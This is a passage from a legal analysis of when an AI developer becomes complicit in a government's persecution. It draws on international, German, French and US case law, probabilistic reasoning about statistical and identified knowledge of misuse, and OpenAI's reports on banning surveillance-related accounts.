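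Article 25(3)(d) could then apply to the same executive. The officials who run the detentions are plausibly a group with a common purpose, and renewing the contract is an intentional act. The prosecutor would have to show that the service contributed significantly to the detentions themselves. Savings on the ministry's passport work would not count. A vendor has some reason to doubt that the court would go this far, because Katanga was a local commander with close ties to the militia he supplied, not a distant company selling a standard product.

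The courts also differ on how sure the helper must be that the help will contribute to the crime. If the executive had read several press reports about the prisons before signing the contract for "document services", the question in Taylor's case would be whether the executive was aware of a substantial likelihood that the service would assist the detentions. The reports prove that the ministry jails believers, but they may not mention translation or record matching, so the executive could know about the crimes without knowing that the product helps. Press reports would be even weaker evidence at the International Criminal Court, where the appeals judges have interpreted the "ordinary course of events" as virtual certainty. A message from the ministry asking for faster processing of believers' letters before the next round of arrests would satisfy either test.

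## Are ordinary business services a special case?

An executive who renews the ministry's contract only for the fee can point out that the company sells the same subscription to anybody who pays. Criminal lawyers call help a neutral act when it is part of the helper's everyday business, would be given to any other customer, and happens to make a crime easier. The judges who acquitted the banker Karl Rasche reasoned similarly, but they offered no general test for telling ordinary business from complicity, and German criminal lawyers have spent decades looking for one.

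### Roles, meanings and knowledge

German courts need a test for ordinary business services because German law defines aiding broadly. A helper need only think a crime possible and accept the risk. Taken literally, this could cover a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a suspicious-looking customer.

The legal theorist Günther Jakobs would clear the ironmonger of complicity because of his social role. In his view, people who keep to an ordinary role do not take part in what others do with their work, even if they know what others plan. A baker who sells a roll to a poisoner, for example, does not take part in the poisoning. Jakobs also imagines a biology student working as a waiter who recognises from his studies that a fruit in the salad is poisonous. Waiters are not expected to know botany, so on this view serving the dish does not make him a killer, though he may be liable for failing to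 rescue the guest.

On Jakobs's view, the developer could probably sell the ministry a standard subscription without being complicit, even if it knew all about the prisons. The view is attractive because it means shopkeepers need not police their customers. But most people would blame the waiter because of what he knew, and the role of an AI developer is too new for anyone to say what it includes. If a company's usage policy defined its role, a developer that had promised to screen its customers would be more open to blame than a rival that had promised nothing.

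Claus Roxin looks instead at whether the help has a recognisable criminal meaning, given what the helper knows. It does if the act it supports would be pointless without the crime, as when a shopkeeper sells a hammer to a man who has said he wants it for a break-in. Supplying raw materials to a factory lacks that meaning, even if the supplier knows that the factory illegally dumps its waste in a river, because the factory needs the materials for its lawful products. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible may normally trust the recipient not to commit one, unless the recipient is visibly inclined to.

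Germany's Federal Court of Justice has largely adopted Roxin's approach. If the recipient's conduct aims exclusively at a crime and the helper knows this, the help loses its everyday character and counts as aiding. If the helper does not know how the recipient will use the help and only thinks a criminal use possible, it is normally not aiding, unless the risk the helper recognised was so high that the helper was in effect choosing to support somebody plainly set on crime. In 2000 the court applied these principles to a bank employee who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously to hide it from the tax authorities.

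### The typist at Stutthof

Irmgard Furchner worked for two years as a shorthand typist in a bank before taking the same kind of job, at 18, at the Stutthof concentration camp near Danzig. She was the only typist at the camp's headquarters from June 1943 until April 1945. A regional court convicted her in 2022 of aiding 10,505 murders and five attempted murders, and gave her a suspended two-year juvenile sentence. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in August 2024.

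The full judgment, *Beihilfe zur systematischen Ermordung der europäischen Juden durch Verwaltungstätigkeit in einem Konzentrationslager* (2024), describes how the commandant dictated letters and orders, then signed the clean copies Furchner typed. The headquarters' correspondence included orders for materials to kill people with Zyklon B and exchanges with other camps about transports to Auschwitz. The surviving papers bore no typist's initials, so the regional court could not tell which of the relevant documents she had typed, but it was satisfied that she had handled most of the official correspondence.

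In its press release, *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024), the court explained that the employee's work was not a neutral act because she was "positively aware" of the crimes and, by continuing it anyway, had in a sense sided with the killers. The court also considered her work essential to a camp that depended on paperwork, and held that her reliability and obedience had given the commandant psychological support.

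Furchner did the same kind of typing at the bank and at the camp, so the skill itself cannot have made it criminal. This counts against a developer who argues that translation and record matching are harmless tasks. But her case differs from a vendor's because she was on the camp's own staff, she could see prisoners from her office window, and the camp had no ordinary function, such as issuing passports, that her work could have served. The court treated the neutral-acts defence as generally unavailable for administrative work in a concentration camp, which leaves open how the defence would apply to a supplier whose customer has a wider range of activities.

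### A customer with lawful and unlawful aims

The court's rule doesn't cover a developer that has learned about the detention unit. One half of the rule deals with a recipient who aims only at crime, and the other with a helper who doesn't know how the recipient will use the help. This developer knows that the ministry will use the model both to jail believers and to catch burglars.

The word "exclusively" makes more sense if it applies to each use of the model rather than to the customer as a whole. Otherwise, a ministry could protect all its suppliers by also doing a little lawful work, such as issuing passports. When an officer has the model match names from believers' letters against residence records in order to arrest the people named, that use has no other aim, even if another officer uses the model lawfully to compare lists of stolen goods.

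The developer could reply that the ministry would want a translation service even if it persecuted nobody, just as Roxin's factory would want its raw materials even if it disposed of its waste properly. This reply works for the passport office's account but not for the detention unit's, because the service directly helps the unit find people to jail, whereas the raw materials go into products that the factory may lawfully make.

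The case is harder to judge if every request reaches the developer through one account and the developer cannot tell which office sent which. It might then say of any particular letter that it only thought a criminal use possible. But if a pharmacist sells a man ten identical bottles, knowing that he means to poison his wife with one of them, nobody would call it a defence that the pharmacist didn't know which bottle he would use. A developer that knows the detention unit relies on the account is in the same position.

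The developer has more protection when it knows less. If it signed the contract for "document services" after reading a few press reports, it probably thinks it only possible that the model will help to jail believers, and the rule presumes that this is not aiding. The exception for a customer plainly set on crime could still apply. The ministry's record of persecution counts towards that exception, as would a request to translate thousands of private letters from the minority's language, but a request to reword passport forms would not.

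The doctrine of neutral acts gives everyday sellers only modest special protection. It mainly brings them up to the level of protection that the international tribunals give everyone. Those tribunals already refuse to convict a helper who is aware of a mere risk, and the "substantial likelihood" they require is not far from the high risk in the German exception. Only Jakobs's version of the doctrine would protect a seller who knows that the buyer will commit a crime.

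### Weighing the benefits of trade

Germany's court asks mainly what the helper knew. In *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, Hajdin (2024) would also change how courts assess the help itself. One of his examples of neutral business assistance is selling computer technology at market rates. He argues that the requirement of a substantial effect excludes very little, since even help that seems trivial usually satisfies it. He proposes that courts weigh the harm a transaction does against the social benefits of that form of cooperation, and he applies this separately to dangerous materials, generic goods and services, and ongoing business relationships.

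Hajdin is right that commerce has a value that a test based only on harm ignores. A rule that made software companies afraid to sell to any government with a bad record would also hurt patients in that country's hospitals. But the result depends on which benefits judges weigh. The benefits of selling language models in general are enormous and will always outweigh the harm to the ministry's prisoners, whereas the benefits of this one contract are only shorter passport queues and some solved burglaries. The narrower comparison seems fairer, because a court can condemn the sale to the detention unit without discouraging sales to hospitals. A model subscription is also both a generic service and an ongoing relationship, so the developer could not defend itself just by showing that its product is ordinary.

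### A bank for Sudan

Banking is the standard example of an ordinary service. In October 2025, a federal jury in New York held BNP Paribas liable for providing banking services to the government of Sudan. The plaintiffs were two men and a woman who had lost their homes and property in Sudan and had since become US citizens. The awards totaled $20.75 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that each plaintiff received between $6.7 million and $7.3 million.

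Hon (2026) explains that the claim in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* covered transactions between 1997 and 2011. The judge applied Swiss law because the bank's Geneva branch had carried out the transactions. Hon is a lawyer at Civitas Maxima, one of several human rights groups that have filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

Swiss law makes an accomplice to a civil wrong jointly liable with the main wrongdoer, but the claimant must prove that the accomplice's conduct was both a natural and an adequate cause of the harm. Conduct is a natural cause if the harm would not have happened, or not in the same way, without it. It is an adequate cause if it tends to produce harm of that kind in the ordinary course of events and by general experience. BNP Paribas' *Further Information Regarding Sudan Litigation* (2025) denied any causal link between the bank's "normal civil banking transactions" and the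 plaintiffs.

In the ministry's case, adequate causation would be fairly easy to show, since finding believers for an office that jails them tends to lead to their imprisonment. Natural causation would be harder to show. If clerks would have found the same people by hand the next morning, a believer could struggle to prove that the model made any difference. On its face, this requirement is stricter than the international tribunals' test, under which help can have a substantial effect without being indispensable.

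The verdict should not be read as a general judgment on neutral services, because juries do not give reasons and because American law restricted this particular service. BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran, and paid a penalty of almost $9 billion. The bank replies that European and Swiss law allowed the transactions, and complains that the judge kept its evidence of this from the jury.

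The bank's appeal rests largely on Swiss law. It argues, for instance, that it cannot be liable as an accomplice because the Sudanese government could not be held liable in Switzerland. In May 2026 the Swiss and US governments filed briefs supporting the bank. The appeal was still undecided on 30 August, when BNP Paribas (2026) said it would soon file its reply to the plaintiffs. A reversal on any of these grounds would do little to settle whether ordinary banking can be complicity in persecution.

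### A cement plant in Syria

In 2012 the cement company Lafarge evacuated the foreign managers of its Syrian plant but kept the plant running with Syrian staff. An internal inquiry later traced about $15.6 million in payments through intermediaries to armed groups and to suppliers linked to Islamic State. In 2019 a Paris appeal court dismissed the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, reasoning that Lafarge had paid to keep the plant open and did not intend to join in Islamic State's crimes.

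France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that decision on 7 September 2021, applying the knowledge standard. Under its *Decision* (2021), accomplices need not belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of the killings. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would leave many accomplices unpunished, although their accumulated acts make such crimes possible.

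The ruling also held that knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation with a "purely criminal" purpose is enough for complicity, so a prosecutor doesn't have to trace the money to a particular killing. This resembles the German rule about recipients who aim exclusively at crime, but the court applied the description to Islamic State as a whole, even though the group also ran courts and collected taxes. A court would be unlikely to call the ministry purely criminal, so a prosecutor would have to show that the model facilitated the detentions and that the developer knew it.

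The complicity charge has survived further appeals but has not yet come to trial. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge of a different offence, financing terrorism. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the court found payments of nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups. It fined the company the maximum €1.125 million, plus €4.57 million for sanctions violations, which Lafarge must pay jointly with four former executives. Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison. The judges rejected the claim of extortion because Lafarge could have closed the plant and had gained cleared roads and passes for its trucks from the arrangement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026) reports that the company and eight co-defendants have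 appealed. The crimes-against-humanity investigation was still open at the time of the verdict.

Lafarge sold an ordinary product, but its payments were hardly ordinary commerce. A closer comparison for the developer would be a firm that sold cement to Islamic State at the usual price. Investigators accused Lafarge of selling cement for the group's benefit, but the company denied it, and the 2021 ruling on complicity concerned the payments.

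### Who does the work?

Money and cement are used up when somebody buys a rifle or builds a prison wall, and neither helps determine who goes to prison. But a model that reads a believer's letter and returns the names in it performs part of the search itself, much as Furchner performed part of the camp's administration.

This weakens the defence of neutrality in two ways. First, the link between the help and the arrest is shorter and easier to trace, since an officer may act on the output itself. Second, the request can reveal the criminal meaning that Roxin looks for. A bank transfer seldom shows what the recipient will buy, whereas an instruction to list everyone who attended an unregistered service and draft their detention papers leaves little doubt about its purpose. An employee who reads it and keeps the account open can no longer say that the company only translates documents. If no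 employee reads it, the request shows only what the company could have learned, which is weaker evidence of complicity than actual knowledge.

A supplier does not become a participant merely because its product does part of the work. A photocopier does part of the work when an officer duplicates an arrest list, but its manufacturer is no more complicit than the firm that sold the paper. Furchner understood what she was typing and could have stopped, while a model has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to its developer. The comparison with her is closest when the developer runs the service and its staff know what the detention unit is asking the model to do. A copy that the ministry runs on its own computers is more like the photocopier, unless the developer knew when it supplied the copy that the detention unit would use it.

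## Is it enough to know that some users will do wrong?

A developer with a very large user base can be almost certain, before it reads any requests, that some of its users work for persecutors. If that certainty made it complicit, nobody could safely offer a general-purpose model to the public. But a developer could serve a great many persecutors without ever having to think about them if the certainty counted for nothing.

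### Two hundred users out of 200 million

Suppose a developer has 200 million users and one in a million uses the model to persecute somebody. (These figures and those in the later calculations are invented.) The expected number of persecuting users is 200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 200. If users act independently, the true number will usually fall between about 170 and 230, and the chance that there are none is roughly 1 in 10^87. But if the developer picks an account at random, the chance that it belongs to one of these users is only one in a million.

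The developer therefore has statistical foreseeability: it knows that some users will do wrong, but not which ones. To know about an identified recipient, it needs specific information about a particular customer or user. A name is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the developer might know that an account compiles lists of believers without knowing who owns it, or know who a customer is without knowing what the customer does.

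A developer that knows some users will do wrong will still find it hard to tell which ones. Suppose 200 of a system's 200 million users are persecutors, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 198 persecutors and about 200,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be a persecutor. If a reviewer then found something 100 times likelier to come from a persecutor's account than from an innocent one, the probability would rise to about 9 per cent. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 91 per cent. An automatic alert is a reason to review an account, but it is far from enough to know what the user is doing.

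### Why the law treats them differently

In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, considers a builder who knows from industry figures that some workers will probably die on a large project. Under the law, the builder does not ordinarily count as having knowingly killed them, but a driver who saw a pedestrian in the road and drove on would. Simons thinks the law is right to treat the builder as much less culpable, and often not culpable at all.

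Part of his explanation is that imposing a highly concentrated risk on someone needs a stronger justification than spreading small risks over many people, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Whether anyone can name the victims matters less. Somebody who plants a bomb on an aeroplane may know nothing about the passengers, but each of them faces an enormous risk.

Almost any small risk becomes a near certainty if repeated often enough. A taxi company with 10,000 careful drivers can be sure that one of them will eventually injure somebody, while a careful driver with one taxi cannot. If this certainty counted as knowledge of the injury, the company would be a knowing wrongdoer merely because it was large. Similarly, a developer with 200 users would probably have no persecutors among them, but it would be odd to think it more virtuous than a larger competitor with the same rate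 of misuse.

The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, makes a similar distinction in its third *Restatement of Torts*. A person who is substantially certain that their conduct will cause harm can count as intending it, but the Institute would limit this rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localised area.

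These principles mainly concern people who cause harm themselves and do not know whom they will hurt. A developer, by contrast, may have a good idea which groups are at risk but not know which users threaten them. The concentration of risk still matters. When an officer uploads a believer's letters and asks who else attends the meetings, the people named in the letters face much greater danger than the public faces from the model's existence.

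The distinction also has a more practical basis, because identified knowledge lets a developer refuse the wrongdoer without refusing everyone else. If it knows that a ministry is persecuting believers, it only has to turn down one customer. But to be sure of helping none of the 200 persecutors it cannot identify, it would have to withdraw the model from 200 million people.

The obvious objection is that this distinction doesn't help the victims. A believer spends just as long in prison whether the police found them through an unknown user's list or a known customer's. Psychologists have long found that people will do more for one identified victim than for a larger number of statistical ones, and the law may simply reflect this bias.

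The objection is a good argument for precautions. If a cheap safeguard would cut the number of persecuting users from 200 to 100, a developer that omits it deserves blame for leaving the other 100 with a useful tool. But that blame is for running a service carelessly, which differs from complicity in what each of the 100 does. The objection is also stronger when misuse is common. If one user in three were a persecutor, each new account would pose a serious risk to someone's freedom, and the developer could hardly excuse itself by saying it did not know which users were persecutors.

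### Sugar, morphine and an answering service

American courts developed their rules for suppliers in cases about ordinary goods. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the government charged sellers of sugar, yeast and cans with joining a conspiracy of illegal distillers in New York State, who had ended up with the goods. Judge Learned Hand, in the appeals court, thought that knowing what buyers would do with lawful goods was not enough to make a seller part of the conspiracy. The seller had to "in some sense promote their venture himself". The Supreme Court also ruled for the sellers, but on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show they knew of any conspiracy.

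Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler. The company had sold morphine for years to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town, who supplied it illegally. By the end, he was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for about 400 average doses a day. The company offered discounts on large orders, and the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that it was supplying doctors who broke the drug laws. The Court distinguished morphine, a restricted drug with an obvious potential for abuse, from sugar, which anyone could buy and sell.

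A general-purpose model is more like the sugar, but that gives the developer little defense if its records resemble Tate's orders. The volume of those orders was strong evidence because no country doctor could have had that many patients in pain. I.G. Farben's directors could explain large shipments of Zyklon B by the need to kill lice. The developer would struggle to find an equally innocent explanation if a ministry's passport office served a region where few people spoke the minority's language, but most of its translation requests were for private letters in that language.

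*People v. Lauria* (1967) is a useful test because the supplier knew that particular customers were breaking the law. Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. He kept separate records for them and tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The California Court of Appeal held that he was not part of a conspiracy to commit prostitution because, although he knew what they were doing, there was too little evidence that he intended to further it.

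The court said a jury could infer intent from knowledge if the supplier had a stake in the crime, for instance by charging criminals inflated prices. The jury could also infer intent if the goods or service had no legitimate use, or if the volume of business was out of proportion to any legitimate demand. None of these applied to Lauria. The ministry's developer might avoid liability on the same grounds if it charged its usual price and the ministry also used the model to catch burglars.

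But the court took into account the seriousness of the crime, and prostitution was a misdemeanour. The judges thought that someone who kept providing an answering service with positive knowledge that customers were using it to extort a ransom or distribute heroin might be liable on knowledge alone. Imprisoning people for their religion is at least as grave as selling heroin, so *Lauria* gives little protection to a developer that knows its service is helping the ministry imprison them.

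All three cases were about conspiracy, which requires an agreement, so they do not settle what aiding and abetting requires. But they show that American courts expected more than an ordinary sale to a customer who might misuse the goods.

### A terrorist group with an account

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied similar ideas to online platforms. A gunman acting for Islamic State killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism statute that makes a person liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and had done too little to remove the group.

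The family alleged that the companies had more than statistical knowledge, because they knew one particular organisation was among their users. The Supreme Court accepted that this was enough to show the companies knew they were playing some role in the organisation's activities, but unanimously rejected the claim. Nobody had alleged that the gunman or the group used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies gave the group special treatment. Their recommendation systems handled its posts like anyone else's. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a communications service for illicit ends. That question came back to the Court in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright dispute.

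*Taamneh* therefore distinguishes knowing about a recipient from knowingly helping with a particular wrong. The family's theory would have made the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere. A developer could fairly rely on the decision if some ministry officials happened to use its consumer app. The decision would be less helpful to a developer that knew the detention unit was using its model to find the people it jailed, because the developer's help would then be connected to a particular wrong, a connection that was missing in *Taamneh*.

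The judges in *Taamneh* weighed help and knowledge together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Someone who merely fails to act is liable only on a strong showing of both. This seems sensible for a message service, but a model that translates a letter and extracts the names does more than fail to remove a user. The developer might still call this passive if no employee took part, and no rule in *Taamneh* settles whether the developer would be right.

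### Some fraction of cases

Two years later, the Court came closer to deciding the case of the 200 unknown users. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and one distributor over weapons that reached its drug cartels. Mexico's basic theory, as Celis (2025) describes it in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)*, was that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent trafficking. But a federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that the companies had themselves participated in unlawful sales. It argued that they had aided and abetted dealers who sold to traffickers.

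Writing for a unanimous Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Kagan (2025) rejected the argument. Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) explains that a seller is not responsible for every crime a buyer commits with its product, even if it foresees misuse "in some fraction of cases." It is responsible only if it knowingly does something to promote the crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the opinion's related point that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to stop from breaking the law.

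Mexico's case had two weaknesses that a claim over the ministry's contract might not share. Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and the manufacturers mostly sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, who sold to the traffickers' buyers. A developer that supplies its model through a cloud host and a local contractor is in a similar position to the manufacturers, at least until someone tells it who the end customer is. A developer that signs a contract with the ministry cannot argue that intermediaries separate it from the customer.

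The ruling concerns an immunity statute for the gun industry, and Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* notes in its title that the industry did not win complete protection. But the Court was applying general principles of aiding and abetting, so its remark about a fraction of cases is good authority for a developer who knows only that some share of users will do wrong. The remark also seems morally right, for the reasons Simons gives. A company that knows its product will do some harm should make it safer, but that knowledge does not make the company a participant in every misuse.

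### A health ministry under a militia

The American case most like the ministry's is *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*. In January 2026, Pillard (2026) allowed this suit against drug and medical equipment companies to proceed in Washington. The plaintiffs are American victims of Jaysh al-Mahdi, a militia that controlled Iraq's health ministry, and their families. They allege that the companies won contracts by paying the militia bribes, typically worth 20 per cent of the price, and giving it free batches of medicine that it could sell on the black market.

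Pillard held that a supplier must know not only that its help is going to a terrorist organisation, but also that the help will be used for further acts of terrorism or will make them materially more likely. The supplier does not need to know the details of each attack, and the victims do not have to show that a particular bribe paid for a particular weapon. Their claims covered only one campaign of attacks in Iraq, whereas the judges in *Taamneh* were worried about liability for attacks worldwide.

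The evidence of knowledge came from ordinary parts of selling to governments, such as contract meetings and compliance work. The companies' agents allegedly finalised contracts at the ministry's headquarters, among armed fighters and posters reading "Death to America". Their compliance staff had access to news reports describing the militia's control of the ministry and how it raised money for attacks. According to the complaint, some American officials called the militia "The Pill Army" because it sometimes paid its fighters in drugs. Later evidence will have to show whether the companies' staff drew the obvious conclusion, since at this stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

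The judges put great weight on the bribes and free goods, which made the dealings far from "business as usual". The developer's subscription involves nothing similar, so a court could distinguish the two cases. But the help is more closely connected to the wrong when an officer uses the model to find a believer than when a militia sells antibiotics to buy ammunition. Pillard explains that courts may infer culpability more easily when the connection is direct. The statute itself would not help the imprisoned believers, because it covers terrorism against US nationals.

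AstraZeneca (2026) and the other companies asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the decision. They describe themselves as suppliers to a US-backed ministry that the American government had asked them to help. The same ministry can be described as a front for a militia or as a health service, and a supplier may have had good reasons for believing the second description.

### From suspicion to knowledge about the ministry

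Suppose the developer has read about the prisons but does not know whether the ministry uses its model to fill them. From what it knows of similar ministries, it puts the probability at 0.3. It then learns that an official has uploaded hundreds of private letters in the minority's language and asked for the names and addresses of everyone mentioned. Among ministries that use the model for persecution, 40 per cent would make such a request. Among the rest, only 2 per cent would, perhaps while investigating a fraud. The request is therefore 20 times as likely if the ministry is using the model for persecution as it is if the ministry is not.

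Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.12 ÷ 0.134 ≈ 0.90

Of a thousand such ministries, 134 would make the request, and 120 of those would be persecutors. If the developer concluded from the request that a ministry was using the model for persecution, it would be wrong about one time in ten.

After the same request, the probability of wrongdoing is much lower if the user was less likely to do wrong to begin with. The table keeps the strength of the evidence at 20 and changes only the starting probability.

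| Who makes the request | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A random user of the consumer app | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| A government office with a good record | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| A security ministry about which little is known | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| The ministry with the prisons | 0.3 | 0.90 |

On these figures, a random user who sends the request is still almost certainly innocent, perhaps a historian with old letters. For the ministry, a probability of 0.90 would be ample reason to stop supplying the service for this work unless the ministry could give a convincing explanation. It would probably also count as the "substantial likelihood" that satisfied the court in Charles Taylor's case, but it would not clearly amount to the virtual certainty that the International Criminal Court's appeals judges have required.

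The starting figure of 0.3 deserves suspicion because it comes from the behaviour of other ministries. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar problem, in which a bus causes harm. Courts will rely on an eyewitness who is about 70 per cent reliable and says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but they are much more reluctant to find against the company merely because it runs 70 per cent of the buses in town. Enoch and colleagues point out that the witness would probably have said something different if the bus had belonged to someone else, whereas the company's market share would have been the same.

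On this view, the ministry's request for names is better evidence than any number of statistics about similar ministries, because an innocent ministry would probably not have made it. If the developer had started with a 0.9 probability of misuse because nine out of ten such ministries misused their software, it would have the same figure but no evidence about this ministry. A court should hesitate to say that the developer knew the ministry would misuse the software. But the developer would be reckless to sign the contract without asking questions, since deciding whether to supply the software does not require the proof needed for a conviction.

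### How OpenAI found users working on surveillance

Developers have often learned about such users because the users told the developers' chatbots what they were doing. OpenAI's February 2025 threat report described a group of accounts whose users had ChatGPT write sales pitches, and edit and debug code, for a tool that monitored social media. The users said the tool sent the Chinese authorities reports on protests in the West, including protests about Uyghur rights. The tool appeared to run at least partly on another company's model. OpenAI banned the accounts and said it had not been able to verify that the authorities received the reports.

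OpenAI's October 2025 report described the proposal for tracking Uyghurs' travel. Another user, also apparently linked to the Chinese government, wanted help designing a "probe" that would search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Others tried to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia and the person behind an account critical of the Chinese government. OpenAI banned these users too. By then it had disrupted more than 40 rule-breaking networks since it began reporting publicly in February 2024, though many of them ran scams or influence campaigns rather than surveillance.

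The February 2026 report described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against critics of the government. The operations included impersonating American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user had also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI banned the account.

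These cases show how quickly a user can become an identified recipient. A request for help with Python code reveals nothing, but the sales pitch that follows may show who wants the software and why. OpenAI did not need the user's name to know enough to close the account. But it would be unfair to date its knowledge from the first request, because the company may not have examined the account until much later. The reports generally describe what investigators found, not how long they took.

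The reports also make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it does not expect this use. It still cannot tell which of its millions of new users work for a police force, but it knows that officials have used its product for this purpose and roughly what they ask for. This is more specific than a prediction that some people will do wrong, so OpenAI has less excuse for not filtering, for example, proposals to match transport bookings against lists of Uyghurs. If an account gets past such a filter, however, that does not make OpenAI a knowing contributor to what the user does.

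### Adding up small suspicions

Many small suspicions can amount to knowledge about a customer if they all concern that customer, but not if each concerns a different one. If a developer has 1,000 government customers and thinks each has a 1 per cent chance of using the model for persecution, it should expect about ten to do so. That total gives it no more reason to suspect any particular customer. It does give the developer a strong reason to check its government customers, but it does not make the developer an accomplice of all of them, or even of the ten.

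Unlike the general knowledge that some users will do wrong, several weak signs about the same customer can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the developer starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that a ministry is using the model to persecute people. It then finds five signs, each three times as likely if the suspicion is true, such as a sudden rise in requests at the time of a crackdown or a change of contact from the passport office to the security department. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3^5 = 243 and raise the probability from 1 to 71 per cent. A company that dismissed each sign separately as too weak would be reasoning badly, and a court need not accept that as an excuse.

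But signs are often not independent. If all five are newspaper articles that rely on the same refugee, they are worth little more than one, and the probability rises only to about 3 per cent. The signs may also be split between people. A sales manager may hear about the new contact while an engineer notices the rise in requests, and neither may think anything of it. The company then has the evidence, but nobody in it knows what the evidence shows. It can be morally to blame for failing to put the signs together, but that is usually a fault of organisation and less serious than going ahead with full knowledge.

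Some cases fall in between. Imagine that a reliable source tells the developer that one of its ten security customers is jailing believers with the model's help, but not which one. The probability that any given customer is responsible is only 10 per cent, which is no higher than if the developer vaguely suspected a single customer. Yet the developer can investigate all ten in a week, or suspend the riskiest features until it has done so. Carrying on as usual would be much worse than serving 200 million people knowing that 200 will do wrong, because the developer has a practical way to find the wrongdoer.

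### Does looking create the duty?

A developer that monitors its service may feel that the law punishes it for being careful. A developer that never looks knows only that some users will do wrong, and *Smith & Wesson* protects it, but one that looks and finds the detention unit can no longer say that it didn't know. In the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Atzili v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, victims of the October 7 attacks on Israel allege that companies running the Binance cryptocurrency exchanges failed to remove users linked to terrorism despite warnings about their accounts. This might worry a company's lawyers, because a company that had received no warnings would have been harder to accuse.

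The worry is real but exaggerated. Discovering the detention unit does not make the developer complicit if it then stops helping, as OpenAI did when it banned its users. The knowledge counts against the developer only if it keeps serving the unit. A company that chooses not to look for fear of what it would find may still be at legal risk, because courts can treat wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding facts that one suspects would reveal a wrong) much like knowledge.

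Before it identified any particular persecutor, the developer already knew that about 200 of its users were persecutors, and this gave it a reason to take reasonable steps to find them. Once those steps identify particular users, the developer has a much stronger duty to stop helping them. A rule that gave no weight to the earlier statistical knowledge would reward the developer whose monitoring was worst.

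How much monitoring is reasonable is a separate question. The 200,000 innocent people whom the filter flagged would probably include a disproportionately large number of believers translating their own letters, journalists investigating the prisons and lawyers preparing appeals, because they use many of the same words as the officers who jail people. Closing their accounts would harm the people the monitoring was supposed to protect, and a stored record of their conversations would be useful to the ministry if it ever obtained one.

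This is a reason to look harder at some customers than at others. If the starting probability of wrongdoing by the ministry is 0.3, the developer could learn a great deal by asking a few well-chosen questions about its work, without intruding on anyone's private correspondence. But even intensive reading of a user's conversations will usually reveal only an innocent person's business when the starting probability is one in a million.

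## What difference does tailoring the technology make?

A developer that adapts its model for the ministry's detention unit has to learn what the unit wants, so it can hardly say it knew only that some of its users would do wrong. Tailoring, which means adapting a product or service for a particular recipient or use, therefore seems a promising way to tell an accomplice from a vendor. American judges considered it in two long lawsuits over computer systems, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the persecution of Falun Gong in China. Neither suit reached trial, so the judges were reasoning about what would follow if the victims' accusations were true.

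### Identity documents for apartheid

In 2002, victims of apartheid were suing dozens of multinational companies in American courts. They accused carmakers, banks and computer firms of aiding and abetting the South African government's crimes, not merely of trading with the country. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over wrongs that violate international law.

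Judge Shira Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided which claims could proceed in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* (2009). To decide what counts as a substantial effect, she compared the acquittal of Karl Rasche, whose bank lent money to the SS, with the conviction of Bruno Tesch, who sold it Zyklon B. She reasoned that money and building materials are fungible, whereas poison gas was the means by which the SS killed people. She held that a company contributes enough if it provides the means of carrying out the violation, but not if it simply does business with a criminal government.

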